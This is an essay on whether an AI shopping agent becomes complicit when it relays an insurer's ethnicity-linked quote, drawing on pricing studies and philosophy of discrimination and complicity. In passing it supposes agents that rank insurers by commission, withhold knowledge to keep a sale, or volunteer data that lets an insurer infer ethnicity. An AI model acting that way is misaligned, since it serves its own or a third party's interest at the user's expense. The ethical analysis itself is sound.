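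ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* found that 33 of 34 insurers in Illinois charged the same driver at least 10 per cent more in minority postcodes than in white ones with similar payouts. Disparities of more than 10 per cent also appeared at 9 of 18 insurers in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, but only in the riskiest areas. In Chicago, Geico quoted the driver $409 in a mostly minority postcode where insurers paid out $172 per car each year, and $338 in a mostly white one where they paid out $216.

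California's insurance department objected that one company's losses in a postcode may differ from the industry average. ProPublica could test this only for Nationwide, which had disclosed its own California losses in a filing. When ProPublica used those losses instead of the industry average, the gap at a Nationwide subsidiary rose from 14 to 21 per cent, so the objection failed in that case.

The other objection is harder to dismiss. Lynch (2017), then chief actuary of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, argued that ProPublica had compared the losses of all drivers in a postcode with the premium for one driver, a careful teacher. Such a teacher may cost the same to insure in two postcodes whose average drivers cost very different amounts. ProPublica had already answered part of this by repeating its analysis for 44 kinds of driver, with similar results. But payouts also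 depend on how much cover people buy, and only California's figures adjusted for that. If drivers in minority areas of Illinois buy less cover, the payouts there understate the cost of insuring the teacher, whose policy is more generous.

Lynch later offered his own evidence in slides for state legislators, *Rating Automobile Insurance* (2021). The slides compare minority and other neighbourhoods using percentages that appear to be loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. If drivers in minority areas were overpaying, the ratio there should be lower.

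| Area | Minority neighbourhoods | Other neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 55.0% | 53.8% |
| Rest of Illinois | 57.2% | 58.5% |
| Missouri | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Texas | 70.2% | 66.0% |

On that reading, only minority areas in Illinois outside Chicago got slightly less back. Loss ratios compare what drivers in a neighbourhood pay with what they claim, so they avoid the mismatch that Lynch complained of. But these ratios come from the insurers' trade association, and they pool companies and drivers. An insurer that overcharged careful drivers in minority areas and undercharged careless ones there could still have an ordinary ratio.

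The usual formulas for a margin of error assume some randomness in prices, but an insurer's software gives the same profile the same price every time. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) derived formulas that fit this case and applied them to ProPublica's Illinois quotes. After allowing for average claims and for whether a postcode was in Chicago, they found that all 34 insurers charged more in minority postcodes, by $34 to $158 a year.

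Huang and Hooker also tested for proxy discrimination by checking how much the apparent effect of local risk on price changed when they added the neighbourhood's racial make-up. The standard formula flagged no insurers, and the corrected one flagged 16. They present this as an illustration of their method, not a verdict on any company. Their correction makes it much less likely that the gaps are a statistical accident, but they used the same single driver, the same pooled claims from 2012 to 2014 and only two controls. Lynch's objection applies to their results as much as to ProPublica's.

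### The "ethnicity penalty" in Britain

Research by Webber Phillips in 2016, which Byrne cites, found that 12 million people in Britain faced higher car insurance prices linked to ethnicity through their postcodes. Citizens Advice later studied the budgets of some 18,000 people who sought its help with debt in 2021, and found that people of colour reported paying £250 a year more for car insurance than white people. Its 2022 report, *Discriminatory pricing*, calls this an "ethnicity penalty" and describes the research as exploratory. The charity also collected 649 quotes for six invented drivers in eight postcodes. According to The Independent's *Motorists paying ‘ethnicity penalty’ for car insurance, says Citizens Advice*, quotes were at least £280 higher where most residents belonged to ethnic minorities.

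The Association of British Insurers replied that its members never use ethnicity and price on individual risk. Everything Citizens Advice found is compatible with the claim about ethnicity, since a postcode can raise the price without anyone using ethnicity. The point about individual risk was a fair criticism, because people in debt are not typical drivers, eight postcodes are very few, and the charity had no claims data. Its 2024 update put the gap at £307 after allowing for gender, age, income and disability, but still not for location or claims.

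Tests with more quotes found similar gaps. Insurance Post's *Exploring the ethnicity penalty in insurance* describes a test in which BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, got quotes for one driver at 6,000 English addresses. Quotes were a third higher in some of the most diverse areas, and the journalists took accident and crime levels into account. Barrow Cadbury Trust's *Driving Change Policy Ideas to Tackle the Car Insurance Poverty Premium* (2025) reports a University of Bristol test with over 1,000 quotes. Drivers in deprived areas paid 15 to 20 per cent more, a difference that the local risks in the study didn't explain. That test concerned poverty rather than ethnicity, but the two overlap in many British cities.

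In December 2025 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British insurers, published the study that Citizens Advice had asked for, *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. They analysed 6.1 million policies sold between 2019 and early 2024, using the insurers' own estimates of what each policy would cost in claims, which no outsider had. They matched each policy to census figures for its immediate area, usually 1,000 to 3,000 people, and compared premiums after allowing for expected claims, age, type of policy, insurer and whether the area was urban.

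Most of the gap disappeared. In Luton, where 43 per cent of residents come from ethnic minorities, it fell from almost £300 to £28 on an average premium of £627. The unexplained gap was £24 in west London, £13 in Bradford and £4 in Ipswich. Barakov and colleagues suggest that overheads, or extra caution where an insurer has few customers, might account for the rest.

With the same controls, prices differed more by age than by ethnicity. Drivers aged 31 to 65 paid about £130 less than those aged 17 to 24. British law lets insurers charge by age if they can show that the difference in price reflects risk.

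This is the best evidence so far on how British premiums relate to claims, and it seriously weakens the charge that insurers simply overprice diverse areas. It is much weaker evidence about proxy discrimination, because the expected claims come from the insurers' own models. In the earlier two-postcode example, the insurer charges 560 in P and 440 in Q, which are also its expected costs. A researcher who controlled for expected costs would find no gap between P and Q, although the whole difference of 120 comes from who lives there.

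Checking expected claims against actual claims would not reveal the 120, because drivers in P do claim 560 on average. The FCA's researchers made that check with patchy data and found that expected and actual claims rose together as areas became more diverse. To find the 120, they would have needed each driver's ethnicity, which British insurers say they don't collect.

The data also leaves out anyone priced out of driving, because it covers only people who bought a policy, and it under-represents areas with more minority residents. Even so, £28 is a much better estimate than £307 of what drivers in a place like Luton pay beyond the risk their insurers predict. The £307 still roughly measures the total burden on one group of people in debt, whatever its cause.

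### Mortgages, where someone else carries the risk

American mortgages allow a better answer to the argument from unmeasured risk. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, guarantee many ordinary home loans against default. They charge lenders fees set by a published grid of credit scores and loan sizes relative to the home's value. A lender with the guarantee loses little if a borrower defaults, so default risk gives it little reason to charge two borrowers in the same cell different rates.

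Bartlett, Morse, Stanton and Wallace (2022) found in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others with equivalent risk, at a total cost of more than $450 million a year. A 2019 version of the paper put the gap at 0.079 percentage points on loans to buy a home and 0.036 on refinancing. On a $300,000 home purchase loan, the gap adds about $237 in interest in the first year.

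They also compared online lenders that use algorithms with traditional ones. In the 2019 version, the algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40 per cent less. In the published version, their gaps on guaranteed loans were similar to those of other lenders, and smaller only on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency. Removing the loan officer from the decision evidently did not remove the disparity. In the 2019 paper, they suggested that both kinds of lender might be charging more to borrowers who shop around less, which would be unrelated to default.

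The main weakness is that an interest rate is only part of a mortgage's price. Borrowers can also pay "points", an upfront sum that buys a lower rate. *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (Bhutta and Hizmo, 2021) used data on rates, points and fees for FHA loans. It too found that minority borrowers paid higher rates, but they also paid fewer points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders offered everyone the same trade-off between rate and points.

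That result covers a different set of loans, so it doesn't refute Bartlett and colleagues, but it means that a gap in rates alone can't prove that one group pays more overall. Likewise, an agent comparing two loan offers can't tell from the rates alone which one costs more overall. All these loans date from before 2020, so the figures describe the lenders of that time better than the models in use now.

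### From the market to one insurer

If the agent in the opening example knew all of this, it would have good reason to believe that some insurers price by protected characteristics, but very little reason to believe that A in particular does. Suppose A adds 120 to this user's price while B and C add nothing. The average surcharge is 40, so an agent that applied the average to each insurer would underestimate A's surcharge and wrongly suspect B and C of adding one.

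The Italian audit comes closest to giving a usable probability that a particular insurer discriminates. Five of its nine insurers seemed to use birthplace or gender, so an agent that accused one of the nine at random would have been right slightly more than half the time. The researchers replaced the companies' names with codes, so readers can't tell which four seemed to use neither. The FCA's study pools insurers and publishes no figures for individual companies.

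ProPublica named companies, but its figures vary with place and method. Garrison, part of the USAA insurance group, charged 9 per cent more in risky minority areas than in comparable white ones in Illinois, 19 per cent more in California and slightly less in Missouri. In Illinois, Farmers Automobile charged more than twice as much in such minority areas by ProPublica's calculation, whereas Huang and Hooker's model of much the same data estimates the difference at about 34 per cent. Both figures look bad for the company, but an agent couldn't responsibly quote either to a user in 2026 as the surcharge on a policy.

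The most informative evidence these studies offer about a single insurer comes from one of the smallest samples. To check that the comparison site wasn't causing the gaps, Fabris and colleagues went to one company's own website in December 2020 and collected 288 quotes for one product, plus 24 repeats, all for fictitious applicants. Changing the birthplace from Milan to Ghana or Laos raised the price by more than €5 in 92 per cent of pairs, while 96 per cent of the repeated searches gave a price within €5 of the original. This is strong evidence about one product at one company in one month.

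## Whether passing on a biased quote makes the agent party to the wrong

Suppose an agent had evidence as strong as that about insurer A. It still would not have set the price of 900, and it would have asked A for a quote in the same way for any other user. To call it complicit is to hold it responsible for contributing to a wrong whose main author is someone else. The argument for doing so has four premises:

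1. A's price wrongs the user, or others in the user's ethnic group.
2. Relaying the price contributes to that wrong.
3. The agent knows this, or should know it.
4. The agent could act otherwise at reasonable cost.

If all four premises are true, the agent shares responsibility for the discrimination. The third depends on what the agent has learned or ought to have found out, and the fourth on how well it can detect a disparity and how burdensome the alternatives are. The first two depend on what makes discrimination wrong and what counts as helping. Philosophers disagree about both, and they built their theories on cases far from price comparison, such as sexist bosses, burglary and torture, so we mostly have to infer what the theories imply for an insurance quote.

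### Does the agent itself discriminate?

A more direct accusation would be that the agent discriminates too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* gives a generic definition of discriminating against people as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. Philosophers read "because" in two ways, one of which requires the trait to be among the discriminator's reasons. An agent that sends every user's details to A doesn't treat ethnicity as a reason for anything, so on that reading it doesn't discriminate.

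On the other reading, it is enough that the trait causally explains the disadvantage. The usual test is whether the victim would have escaped the disadvantage without the trait. This seems to apply to the agent, which would have reported 780 if the user had belonged to the other group. But it would also apply to a letter carrier who delivered A's quote, which suggests that the test is too broad. A similar worry appears in the encyclopedia's example of a landlord who turns away a tenant because of the tenant's religion. The tenant's grandparents passed on the faith, so their teaching helps to explain the refusal, yet it would be strange to say that the landlord refused because of their teaching. In any case, it is A's price that disadvantages the user, and hearing about it is probably useful.

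The encyclopedia also describes a restaurant owner who refuses to hire people of one race because his customers are racist. Even if he doesn't share their prejudice, he discriminates because he makes race a reason in his own decision. An agent would be in the same position if it stopped sending users of one ethnicity to certain insurers because those insurers preferred other customers. An agent that only relays quotes doesn't use ethnicity as a reason in this way, so the case against it has to rest on its contribution to what A does.

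### What makes the price wrong

In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argued that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, treating them as having lower moral worth. Whether an act demeans depends on what it means in its social setting, so someone can demean a person without intending to. Hellman (2020) notes in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that openly sorting people by race or sex is more likely to demean them than applying a neutral rule with unequal effects. The theory therefore fits a surcharge for ethnicity that A deliberately writes into its formula well, but it is a poor fit for a postcode effect that nobody at A has noticed.

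On this theory, whether a messenger is party to the wrong depends on what passing on the message means, not on the messenger's intentions. "A would charge you 900" attributes the price to A and hardly demeans anyone. An agent that explained the price by saying "drivers like you cost more" would come much closer to demeaning the user, whatever it or its designer intended.

Benjamin Eidelson's 2015 book *Discrimination and Disrespect* argues that the wrong of discrimination lies in the discriminator's attitude. One person disrespects another by giving their interests less weight than other people's, or by failing to treat them as an individual who runs their own life. If A's managers know about the surcharge and don't care, they disrespect the user. If the model has picked up ethnicity through postcodes and nobody knows, disrespect is harder to find, except perhaps in the failure to check.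 A messenger with no attitude towards the user doesn't disrespect them, but the people who run a comparison site could, for example if their staff had shown them the gap between 900 and 780 and they had ignored it.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen defends a third answer, that discrimination is wrong because of the harm it does. This covers both the unnoticed postcode effect and the deliberate surcharge, since both cost people money. It also makes the wrong depend on who ends up worse off, which isn't always obvious. In the earlier example with two postcodes, the proxy effect costs group 1 money on average but saves money for its members in Q.

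Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that neutral rules with unequal effects need not be unjust, and gives three reasons. First, a disadvantage in one area need not be unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. Second, justice is about individuals, and group averages hide how individuals within each group fare. Third, calling such rules unjust in themselves requires valuing equality even when it helps nobody. For example, Insurer A could close the gap between its two drivers by charging both 900, but the user would be no better off.

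If harm is what matters, the agent has to ask whether relaying the quote makes anyone worse off. It doesn't make this user worse off, because A is still their cheapest option. Any harm the agent contributes to would have to fall on other people.

Sophia Moreau argues in *Faces of Inequality* that discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them unfairly, denying them basic goods, or taking away their deliberative freedom. This is the freedom to make decisions about one's life without having to count traits such as race as costs or keep them constantly in mind. A driver in Italy who was born in Ghana and has read the audits has to treat their birthplace as a cost when thinking about buying a car. The user in the example has never heard of the 780, so they pay the surcharge without factoring it into their decisions.

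An agent that warned the user about a likely surcharge would therefore be the one to bring ethnicity into the decision. That is a poor reason to stay silent, because the user pays the surcharge either way and can act on it only if they know about it. But it is a reason to phrase the warning carefully and not to attach one to every quote on thin evidence.

Hellman later added a duty not to compound injustice. *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2017) traces the idea to a 1969 American case in which the court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept Black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. Her 2020 paper gives an insurance example. Amy's partner has abused her, which makes her more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer that prices accurately will charge her more. The insurer didn't cause the abuse, but it uses the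 abuse as a reason to charge her more, which adds a financial injury to the physical one.

To compound an injustice in this sense, someone must take the earlier injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for what they do, and must make its harm worse or more lasting. In another of Hellman's examples, a lender stops using income because employers' racism has depressed a Black applicant's salary. It uses credit history, health and marital status instead, but racism has probably damaged those as well.

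The duty covers more than proxy discrimination. In the two-postcode example, the discrimination-free price keeps a charge of 100 for heavy traffic in P. If group 1 lives beside the traffic because landlords elsewhere once turned its members away, that charge compounds an injustice even though it accurately reflects the cost of claims. But Hellman thinks the duty gives only a reason, which other reasons can outweigh, such as an insurer's need to cover its costs. She thinks the reason is strong enough to rule out charging Amy more, though competition may make a law necessary. She does not require proof that injustice lies behind a statistical pattern, because people have to act on the best evidence they have, but the reason is weaker when an injustice is less likely.

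An agent that relays A's quote doesn't meet the first condition, because it would relay the quote no matter what had produced it. Hellman contrasts the insurer with a mere bystander. A comparison site that used a credit score to decide which lenders to show someone would meet the first condition. The site would itself be doing, on a small scale, what the lender in Hellman's example does.

If A sets out to charge people by ethnicity, all these theories give some reason to call the price wrong, so premise 1 is well supported. If postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity and nobody at A knows, the premise rests mainly on harm and compounded injustice. Lippert-Rasmussen (2025), in *Wrongful Discrimination*, now doubts that any single account will work, and finds that accounts based on harm, disrespect and unequal social relations all explain algorithmic discrimination less well than they explain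 the standard cases. To judge how serious A's conduct is, an agent therefore needs to know how the price gap arose as well as how big it is.

### When the wrong is complete

Nobody can contribute to a wrong that is already over. In *On complicity and compromise*, a summary of their 2013 book of the same name, Lepora and Goodin (2017) exclude from complicity any involvement that has no causal effect on the wrong, such as pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past. So whether the agent can contribute to A's wrong depends on whether A wrongs the user by calculating the 900, by offering it or by collecting it.

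If the wrong is A's calculation of the price, the agent relays the quote too late to contribute to it. Filling in the form can contribute, because A's rating engine produced the 900 quote only after the agent sent it the user's details. If the wrong is the offer or the sale, relaying the quote is one of the steps that bring it about. The most natural view seems to be that A wrongs the user by offering worse terms, and more seriously by taking the money, since a price that A calculated but never showed to anyone would have cost nobody anything.

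An agent that relays a discriminatory refusal contributes less to the wrong than one that relays a biased price, although the refusal may do the user far more damage. The lender has already denied the loan, and the agent adds nothing to that denial by reporting it. The user learns that they need to try elsewhere and may be able to challenge the decision.

### Three accounts of complicity

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are complicit in what a group does, and accountable for it, if they intentionally take part in its project, regardless of how much difference they make. In the chapter *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, he observes that the most important harms of modern life come from collective action and that individuals rarely affect whether they occur. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), he applies this idea to American government lawyers who wrote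 memoranda defending abusive interrogations after 2001. Many of the abuses would probably have happened without the memoranda, but he still considers the lawyers possible accomplices. Similarly, someone who gives a burglar a spare set of tools is an accomplice even if the first set never breaks, because the help only needs to have been capable of making a difference.

Lepora and Goodin set a lower bar in one respect, because they don't require a person to join in the wrong. Their 2013 book distinguishes participating in a project from contributing to it from outside. Someone who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door contributes to the troop's project without becoming a member. The book also describes a doctor who prescribes sedatives to a woman, knowing that she will secretly drug her husband with them. The doctor is complicit even though he does it for the money and has no interest in her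 plan. A person has what the book calls a case to answer if they contribute to a wrong, knowing that it is a wrong and that they are contributing, though they may have a perfectly good answer.

How much blame follows is a separate calculation. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of the book, gives their formula as

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the blame for complicity. RF is the person's responsibility, which depends on how voluntary the contribution was and how much the person knew. BF is how bad the wrong is, CF is the size of the contribution, and SP is how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purposes. The contribution counts for more if it was essential, close to the harm or hard to reverse, or if the person helped plan the wrong.

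For an agent that doesn't share A's purposes, the second term is zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent knows for certain that A discriminates (RF = 1) but only relays the quote (CF = 0.1), while another only suspects it (RF = 0.5) but recommends A (CF = 0.4). The badness is the same for both, so the second agent bears twice as much blame, 0.2 times the badness against 0.1. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the multiplication is best read as a way to show that the first term is zero if responsibility or contribution is zero. Most of the book's examples are also far worse than an insurance surcharge, so even an agent that scores high on the other factors would be responsible for a modest wrong.

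John Gardner's *Complicity and Causality* (2007) argues that accomplices, like main wrongdoers, must make a difference to the world, but they do so through what the main wrongdoer does. Someone who lends a burglar tools that the burglar uses is complicit, even if the burglar could have got in without them. A failed attempt to help is not complicity, though it may be wrong in itself.

Gardner also thinks failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice. In practice it often doesn't, because people are usually better placed to prevent their own wrongs than other people's. An agent can't change A's formula, so it would be hard to blame the agent for not changing it.

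None of these accounts requires an agreement between the agent and A. In *Complicity*, Bazargan-Forward (2017) describes a woman with a grudge against a bank who sees people robbing it and distracts the police. Under English and American law she is an accomplice, although the robbers don't know she exists. Likewise, the lack of a contract doesn't excuse an AI agent that fills in A's web form without A's cooperation.

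### Four messengers

Applying the accounts to particular go-betweens shows how they differ. Lepora and Goodin discuss a much darker version of the letter carrier case. The other cases and their verdicts are inferences from the theories.

| Messenger | Kutz | Lepora and Goodin | Gardner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter carrier with A's sealed quote | Not part of A's project | Contributes unknowingly, so no blame | Helps the sale slightly |
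| Interpreter at a meeting with A | Joins the conversation, not the pricing | Knows what was said, so may have a case to answer | Makes this sale possible |
| Broker with A on a chosen panel | Joins in selling A's policies | Central and repeated contribution | Brings A customers |
| AI agent that fills in forms and ranks results | Unclear whose intention counts | Contribution grows with each choice | Sets off the calculation and influences the sale |

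A 2013 review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs* mentions its example of the Nazi postman, who delivered death sentences and plans for the Holocaust with the rest of the mail. When an ordinary letter carrier delivers A's quote, the wrong is smaller, and the carrier doesn't know what is in the envelope. The carrier also handles every letter the same way and has no say over which insurers write to whom. If relaying were always like this, premise 2 would be technically true but of little interest.

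An interpreter can't avoid understanding the terms. If A's salesman tells a customer that people from their country pay more, the interpreter has to repeat it, in the first person, in the customer's language. The remark may demean the customer, but the salesman is the one who makes it. The interpreter does make possible a sale that might not have happened otherwise. Even so, it is hard to think that the interpreter should have softened or omitted the remark, because the customer would then have decided based on false information. So the interpreter's part in the sale needs a justification, and the interpreter has a very good one if they translated everything faithfully.

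The broker has chosen A and can drop it when the panel comes up for review. On Kutz's account this is the clearest of the four cases, since the broker and A are jointly selling A's policies at A's prices. Kutz accepts that some participants don't know about the particular wrong, and that this changes how others should respond to them. The broker's choice may also affect A's reputation, because a place on the panel next to B and C makes A look like any other respectable insurer. Lepora and Goodin call it complicity by consorting when keeping company with a wrongdoer contributes to the wrongdoing.

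An AI agent may do more than the broker in some ways and less in others. Its part in calculating the quote depends on what information it sends. An agent that enters "Ghana" as the place of birth on the Italian comparison site supplies the fact that raises the quote, but it couldn't honestly have entered anything else. If it volunteers information that the form doesn't require, such as a spending history that A's model can use to infer ethnicity, it contributes in a way it could have avoided. Ranking the quotes by price then helps A get the sale, even if the user wanted that order.

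Kutz and Gardner disagree most about contributions that turn out to be superfluous. Bazargan-Forward imagines a villain who collects hundreds of small donations to hire an assassin and ends up with far more than the assassin charges. No single donation was necessary, so it is hard to say which donor caused the murder. A's pricing is a little like the murder, because A would presumably keep charging by ethnicity if any one agent stopped sending it customers. But if this agent alone brought A and the user together, Kutz and Gardner can agree that it contributed to the surcharge on this user.

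Scale also narrows the gap between them. If an assistant brings A 1,000 users like this one, A collects 120,000 a year more from them than it would from 1,000 drivers in the other group. An insurer might change its prices to keep an assistant that brings in that many customers, though it would hardly notice losing one small-town broker.

Commission raises a further problem, because an agent on 10 per cent earns an extra 12 a year from A's surcharge, or 12,000 from 1,000 such users. The agent profits from the discrimination, but this doesn't mean that it shares A's purposes, any more than the doctor shared his patient's, since the agent would do just as well if A charged everyone 900. Gardner says that multinational companies that make money from roads and ports built with slave labour arguably commit a wrong of their own, which may not be best described as complicity. An agent that keeps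 the extra 12 could be open to the same criticism even if premise 2 were false.

### "I only reported the truth"

A truthful report can still help a wrongdoer. A lookout, for example, is useful to burglars only if he tells them the truth. Kutz discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who kept watch in the street during a break-in at a liquor store and was convicted as an accomplice.

An agent can reply that the lookout informs the burglar, whereas the agent informs the person A is overcharging. This is a good defence of passing on the quote, since the user asked what A would charge and the answer helps them decide. But the agent also informs A when it sends the user's postcode, age and credit details, which are equally truthful and which A uses to set the price. The agent's best defence of sending them is that the user asked for a quote and false answers could have left them without valid insurance.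 Neither point has much to do with whether the quote of 900 is true. The agent also can't defend its choice and ranking of insurers as truthful, because a decision can't be true or false.

This defence sometimes relies on the actuarial one, that A's price correctly predicts what the user will cost. Hellman distinguishes injustices that make data inaccurate from those that leave it accurate. When managers unfairly mark women down, the women's performance reviews are inaccurate. A test can accurately record the poor skills someone has because their school was underfunded, but it still carries that injustice forward. So even if the agent reports the price correctly and the price correctly predicts claims, neither fact shows that A has treated the user fairly.

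### "Someone else would have passed it on"

An agent may excuse passing on a biased quote by saying that the customer would have got the same quote elsewhere. This is often true, because several assistants and comparison sites offer quotes. Gardner discusses the same excuse from an arms dealer whose competitors would have supplied the same weapons on the same day. In Gardner's view, the dealer adds his own deals to the world and prevents similar deals by his rivals, but he can't subtract one from the other, because he has to answer for his own deals in a way that he doesn't for theirs. He can appeal to the deals he prevented only if he went into the business to prevent them, and no ordinary arms dealer did.

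Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, reaches a similar view from the case of Bernhard Lösener, a lawyer in the German Interior Ministry who helped draft the Nuremberg Laws of 1935. Lösener later said he had stayed in his post to reduce the number of people the laws would persecute, and Luban accepts that he did reduce it to some extent. Without him, the laws would still have come into force and would probably have been harsher. Luban still thinks it would be "insane to deny causation", because Lösener helped write them. The harm he did and the harm he prevented were both real and don't cancel out.

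Nothing about an insurance quote compares with this, but the defence has the same structure. It works for those who use their position to do better than their replacement would have. Suppose a rival assistant would have put A at the top of the list without comment. An agent that did exactly the same could not use the defence, but one that showed the same price with a note that it depends on a credit-based score fairly could, provided that its designers had such improvements in mind.

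Someone who cares only about outcomes will object that this argument worries too much about who is to blame. If the agent drops A and the user gets the same quote elsewhere, A still collects 900 and nothing has improved. This is a good reason not to expect much from the agent's withdrawal, and it bears on premise 4. But it doesn't affect premise 2, because the agent still made this sale happen, however little good it would do by stopping.

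The excuse that another assistant would have relayed the quote anyway is also weaker for the largest companies. A developer whose model runs several competing assistants can't use that excuse if the other assistant runs on the same model.

### "The user is better off knowing the price"

This defence is the strongest, because it is plainly true for this user. A's quote saves them 50, and they learn something about the market that they can use next year.

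A may still have wronged the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes local from overall disadvantage with the example of a woman whose boss fires her because of her sex and who then finds a better-paid job. She is better off overall, but her boss still disadvantaged her with respect to the job she lost. Similarly, A's offer leaves the user better off than no offer from A would, but worse off than a driver in the other group, to whom A would have offered 780. The defence therefore doesn't refute premise 1.

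It offers a justification for the agent's contribution but doesn't show that the agent contributed nothing. Lepora and Goodin would agree. They write that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation", and the reviewer gives the example of Oskar Schindler, who dealt with Nazis and contributed to their war effort while protecting more than 1,700 Jews. Lepora and Goodin insist on calling a lesser evil an evil, because people who deny their complicity stop looking for ways to reduce it. For an agent, that might mean showing A's price while still considering whether it could add a warning or find the user a fourth quote.

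The sale also affects people other than the user. Each sale rewards A for its pricing, and drivers in the same group who buy from A later may bear some of the harm. Insurer B, which charges everyone 950, loses a customer to a competitor that discriminates. But these effects are small for any one sale, and it would be perverse to make the person A is overcharging pay another 50 to prevent them.

That raises a serious objection to premise 2. If bringing A a customer contributes to A's discrimination, then becoming a customer contributes more, since the user is the one who pays A the 900. The argument therefore seems to make users complicit in the discrimination they suffer. One could conclude that relaying the quote and buying the policy are both innocent, and that A alone is responsible.

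A third and better defence is that the user contributes to the wrong but isn't to blame for it. They have an excellent reason to take the cheapest policy, and they aren't obliged to pay more to boycott A when its surcharge has already left them with less money. The same reason excuses the agent to the extent that it acts for the user. It doesn't excuse what the agent does for itself, such as listing A first because A pays a higher commission, or withholding what it knows to avoid losing the sale.

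### Who answers when the agent is software

All three accounts of complicity assume someone who can intend, know or answer for what they do. A language model can write competently about why A's price may be discriminatory, but people disagree about whether it knows this in the sense that matters for blame. The answer makes little difference in this case.

Bazargan-Forward compares two ways of trying to have an enemy killed. In one, the plotter asks a friend who is 60 per cent likely to do it. In the other, the plotter builds a machine that works 60 per cent of the time. Both succeed, and Bazargan-Forward argues that the plotter is liable on exactly the same basis in each case, because the plotter culpably brought about the death, whether through a person or a device. Companies that offer AI agents don't intend discrimination, so they are much less culpable than the plotter. But a company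 that has an assistant fetch quotes has still relayed them, whether the assistant is more like a person or a device.

The kind of assistant might affect whether anyone else is also responsible. Gardner stresses that a paid hitman is still responsible as the killer. If a company employs a human broker, the broker can notice something odd about A's prices and has to answer for ignoring it. If the company instead uses software that can't be responsible for anything, there is no broker to share responsibility. It would be strange if this reduced the company's own responsibility, since the company chose to do without the broker.

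Often one company, the developer, trains the assistant's model and another, the operator, sets it up to fetch quotes. The online summary of Lepora and Goodin has two examples close to these roles. A researcher who develops a better facial recognition algorithm contributes to later harms but may not be to blame for them. Consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people are full participants in the wrong. A developer with no particular knowledge of insurance resembles the researcher. An operator that adapts the model to sell policies, but not to discriminate, falls somewhere between the two. It would be a full participant, like the consultants, if it tuned the assistant to send A the customers whom A overcharges most.

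Responsibility can be assigned more precisely by looking at who makes each decision. In Insurify's ChatGPT app, Insurify chooses the partner insurers and earns the commission, while OpenAI's model conducts the conversation. Insurify must therefore justify its choice of insurers. If the model tends to describe the cheapest quote as the best deal, and Insurify never asked it to, OpenAI is more responsible, though Insurify could have noticed and told the model to stop. In Liberty Mutual's app, the insurer relays its own price, so only OpenAI could be complicit in another company's wrong. Meta builds and runs Muse, so it can't refer complaints to another company.

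Each company is responsible for its own contribution, and the shares of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. Evidence that the operator was careless therefore doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility, and A's responsibility doesn't shrink when others also contribute.

The division of labour makes it easier for everyone to remain ignorant of bias. The developer understands the model but may never look at a quote. The operator sees thousands of quotes but may never compare them, and A may not have checked what its postcodes are proxies for. If the assistant also has standing permission to buy, nobody may look at the price at all. Whoever designed that arrangement removed the last point at which a person might have questioned the price, and so became responsible for checking for bias beforehand.

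## What the agent knew or should have known

The case for calling the agent complicit depends on premise 3, that the agent knows or should know that A's price is discriminatory. An agent that is unaware of the gap between 900 and 780 may still be at fault for not knowing. A comparison site that lists A could know about the gap, be at fault for not knowing, or be unaware of it through no fault of its own.

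| State | At the comparison site |
|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Analysts have compared A's quotes and found that it charges one ethnic group more for the same record |
| Reasonable notice | Customers have sent in pairs of quotes that show the gap, and nobody has followed them up |
| Wilful ignorance | An analyst offers to compare A's quotes, and a manager who strongly suspects A refuses, to avoid learning the answer |
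| Innocent ignorance | Nothing has pointed to a problem, and a sensible check would not have found one |

Someone has reasonable notice when they have enough information that they should have recognised another party's discriminatory practice. Most disputes are about reasonable notice, because companies rarely admit they knew and outsiders can rarely prove it.

### When ignorance is a fault

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford described a shipowner who suspects his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants, where it sinks. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because his evidence gave him no right to believe it.

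In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith distinguishes the act that leaves someone ignorant from the harmful act they later commit because of that ignorance. In her example, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, unaware of the danger because he hasn't read a recent issue of his medical journal. He is to blame for not reading it, which Smith calls the "benighting act". It is less clear whether he is also to blame for the injury, because another doctor who skipped the same issue may never treat such a baby. At a comparison site, the benighting act might be a decision, made when the site was built, never to compare prices across groups, and the later harmful acts would be relaying biased quotes.

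Gideon Rosen thinks this kind of blame is much rarer than people suppose. In *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), he argued that someone who acts from ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant. That requires them to have earlier neglected something they knew they ought to do. If they didn't know they ought to do it, the same test applies to that ignorance, and so on back to a point where someone knowingly did wrong. At many companies nobody has ever thought "we ought to test for this, and we won't", so on Rosen's view there may be nobody to blame.

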